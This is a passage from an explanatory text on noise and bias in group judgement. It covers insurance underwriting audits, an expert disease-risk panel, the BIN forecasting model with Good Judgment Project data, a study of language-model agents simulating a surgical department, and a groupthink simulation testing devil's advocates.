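To get a single figure that outsiders can understand, auditors divide the difference between two judgements by their average and repeat this for every pair. In an interview with *Issues in Science and Technology* (2022), Kahneman describes an audit at an insurance company, where many underwriters set premiums for the same cases. According to *How noisy is your company* in strategy+business, the median difference between two underwriters was 55 percent, while executives had expected about 10 percent. Premiums of $10,000 and $17,600, for example, differ by 55 percent on this measure.

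Experts who face an unfamiliar problem can disagree much more. In *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis*, Ewen, Canessa and colleagues (2026) asked seven wildlife-health experts about the risks of moving the sihek, a kingfisher that is extinct in the wild, to a Pacific atoll. The experts estimated, for example, how likely a released bird was to carry a given disease. The average difference between two experts' estimates ranged from 94 percent for one disease-causing organism to 151 percent for another. A difference of 151 percent means one estimate is about seven times the other.

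The experts then saw one another's anonymous estimates, discussed them online and could revise their own. Noise rose for nine of the twenty quantities, fell for seven and stayed the same for four. Ewen and colleagues conclude that the experts probably had lasting differences in how they pictured the problem, though the panel had received no formal training beforehand. They warn that "absence of noise is not absence of error". Even if all seven experts had given the same number, it could not have been checked, because there were no released birds to compare it with.

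### Splitting forecast errors into three parts

Researchers can estimate both kinds of error when forecasters predict many events and the outcomes are available. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) does this with the BIN model, which adds lack of information as a third source of inaccuracy. The paper illustrates the three sources with an example in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters state the probability of two heads. A forecaster who knows nothing about the tosses should answer 25 percent.

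- Information: a forecaster who learns the result of the first toss answers 0 or 50 percent. These answers vary, but they vary with the outcome.
- Bias: a forecaster who learns nothing, but believes the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, answers 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent.
- Noise: a forecaster who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one also answers 0 or 50 percent, but this variation has nothing to do with the outcome.

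In the model, an event happens if a hidden quantity Z* is above zero. Each forecaster has a personal reading of that quantity, Z, and turns it into a probability. Then

bias = mean of Z − mean of Z*

information = covariance of Z and Z*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*

The variance of Z* is 1, so information runs from 0 for someone who knows nothing to 1 for someone who knows everything. The model assumes everyone in a group has the same expected bias, information and noise, so it describes groups rather than individuals.

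Separating bias from noise requires more than one event. In Satopää and colleagues' tests on artificial data, the estimates became more precise as the number of questions rose from 10 to 200. Their real data came from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of people predicted political and economic events, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. Each comparison between groups used 87 to 191 questions.

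The project randomly assigned some forecasters to a tutorial on probability, and some to teams that could debate one another's predictions. Its best 2 percent, the "superforecasters", later worked together in elite teams. These are the estimates for forecasts made 30 days before the outcome:

| Comparison | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals without and with training | 0.46 → 0.45 | 0.34 → 0.34 | 0.91 → 0.70 |
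| Trained individuals and trained teams | 0.42 → 0.31 | 0.31 → 0.45 | 0.77 → 0.54 |
| Trained teams and superforecasters | 0.22 → −0.09 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.65 → 0.28 |

A positive bias means that forecasters overestimated the chance of a change from the status quo. Training reduced noise but hardly changed bias, although its designers had meant it to reduce biases. Teamwork improved all three parts. The superforecasters did best, but the project chose them for their accuracy, so this comparison is weaker evidence of the effect of working in elite teams.

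Satopää and colleagues also estimated that removing all noise would cut the error score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, by about 50 percent. Removing bias would cut it by about 25 percent, and complete information would remove the rest.

These percentages don't show how much of a group's error its members share. In the BIN model, bias is a tilt in the same direction across all questions. Suppose every forecaster overrates the chance of one event and underrates the chance of another because they all read the same misleading newspaper. The two errors cancel in the average across questions, so the model counts them as noise, even though no member of the group could correct them. β in the Binghamton simulations is a shared error of this kind. The model also estimates how similar the group's forecasts of the same event are, but Satopää and colleagues point out that the similarity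 may come from shared information or shared misconceptions.

### More agreement among simulated surgeons

An experiment with AI agents shows how agreement can rise without becoming better evidence. In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) built a surgical department of seven language-model agents in October 2026. The agents discussed 20 published cases of degenerative cervical myelopathy, in which worn parts of the spine press on the spinal cord in the neck. Agents such as the radiologist and neurologist reported on each case, then a deputy and a rehabilitation physician argued about treatment before the chair decided.

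Bai and colleagues generated the medical reports once and reused them in every run, changing only the instructions for the chair and the deputy. One chair was given no particular style, and the others were told to be consultative, autocratic or avoidant. Each version of the department discussed every case three times.

| Chair | Decided to operate now | All three runs agreed | Full agreement expected by chance |
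|---|---|---|---|
| No particular style | 57% | 50% | 25% |
| Consultative | 52% | 40% | 25% |
| Autocratic | 93% | 85% | 81% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 90% | 86% |

The last column assumes that each run draws its decision at random, in the proportions that the chair used overall. The autocratic chair decided to operate now in 56 of 60 runs and asked for more tests in the other four, so three random draws would match with probability

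(56/60)³ + (4/60)³ ≈ 0.81

Its observed agreement was only about 4 points higher than this. Agreement under the chair with no particular style exceeded chance by 25 points. Fleiss' κ, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.31 for both the chair with no particular style and the avoidant chair, and 0.20 for the other two. These figures are very uncertain, and the researchers added this analysis after fixing their plan.

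Bai and colleagues use "noise" for scatter between repeated runs of the same department, which resembles occasion noise rather than disagreement among members. By "bias" they mean a shift away from the decisions made under a chair with no particular style. They had no right answers to compare the decisions with, because the published treatment was only one medical team's choice. The study therefore shows that the chair strongly influenced the decisions, but not that it made them worse. The instructions mostly affected timing, since the department still planned surgery in 88 to 100 percent of runs.

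In one case, a 75-year-old man had trouble walking and signs of both spinal cord compression and excess fluid in the brain. The chair with no particular style chose surgery in one run, conservative care in another and further tests in the third. The autocratic chair chose the same neck operation all three times and never mentioned the fluid. The man's real doctors had performed that operation, but his walking kept getting worse over the following year, and they then inserted a shunt to drain the fluid.

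### Matching remedies to errors

Collecting separate estimates and pooling them reduces noise. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues applied the BIN model to several ways of combining the tournament's forecasts. Simple averaging helped almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets, in which people trade on the outcome, and more complex statistical methods also reduced bias and made better use of information.

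Common criteria also reduce noise, but everybody then shares any error in them. If the phone team adopted a checklist that left out battery life, the forecasts would be closer together and the one member who knew about the power cuts would have less influence. The autocratic chair had a similar effect on the surgical department by replacing varying decisions with one policy. An organisation should therefore check its criteria against outcomes before it enforces them.

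Adding similar members does little to reduce a shared bias, as the formula for correlated errors implies. In Arbuzov's example, the average of twelve judges whose biases correlate at 0.9 is almost as biased as a single judge, although its noise falls to 29 percent of a single judge's. Arbuzov therefore recommends choosing judges whose biases differ, which may mean bringing in members from outside the group.

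Outcome feedback helps against a bias that keeps the same direction, as with the corrected box-office forecasts, but it helps much less against errors that change direction from case to case.

A group can also tell some members to disagree. Teams in the forecasting tournament received warnings about conformity and instructions to question one another, and their bias was about a quarter lower than that of individuals with the same training. But team members also shared information and saw one another's predictions, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the reduction came from dissent.

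A computer simulation of groupthink isolates the effect of a devil's advocate. Groupthink is Irving Janis's term for a close group's pursuit of unanimity at the expense of realistic judgement. In the simulation, nine decision makers sit among forty outsiders on a grid. Each person holds one idea, made up of seven yes-or-no choices. At each turn, a person looks at the neighbours' ideas and, if any is better, copies one answer from the best. The decision makers start with the same answers to four of the choices, as if following an established routine, and discount the advantage of outsiders' ideas to varying degrees.

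The more the group's members discounted outsiders, the sooner they agreed, the fewer ideas they considered and the worse their decision was. If they ignored outsiders completely, they could never change the four answers they all shared, so they could consider only 2³ = 8 of the 128 possible ideas.

The researchers then made one to four of the nine members devil's advocates. For each of the seven choices, an advocate took the answer least common among the other decision makers. With advocates, groups that heavily discounted outsiders considered more ideas and made better decisions, and the most closed groups benefited most. In open groups, advocates made decisions worse, because each one replaced a member who would have learned from outsiders.

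This supports assigned dissent as a remedy for a narrow search, but does not test it against the kind of bias that β represents. The simulated decision makers share starting answers but not mistaken beliefs about the values, so they recognise a better idea whenever an advocate suggests one. But in the biased version of the three-choice phone problem, an advocate who proposed adding a torch would have persuaded nobody.

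A real advocate can also question the evidence behind the group's shared view, for example by asking who answered the survey, whereas the simulated advocates only reverse other people's answers. One could test how well dissent corrects shared bias by giving all nine decision makers the same distorted values, then comparing advocates who only oppose the majority with advocates who know some of the true values.
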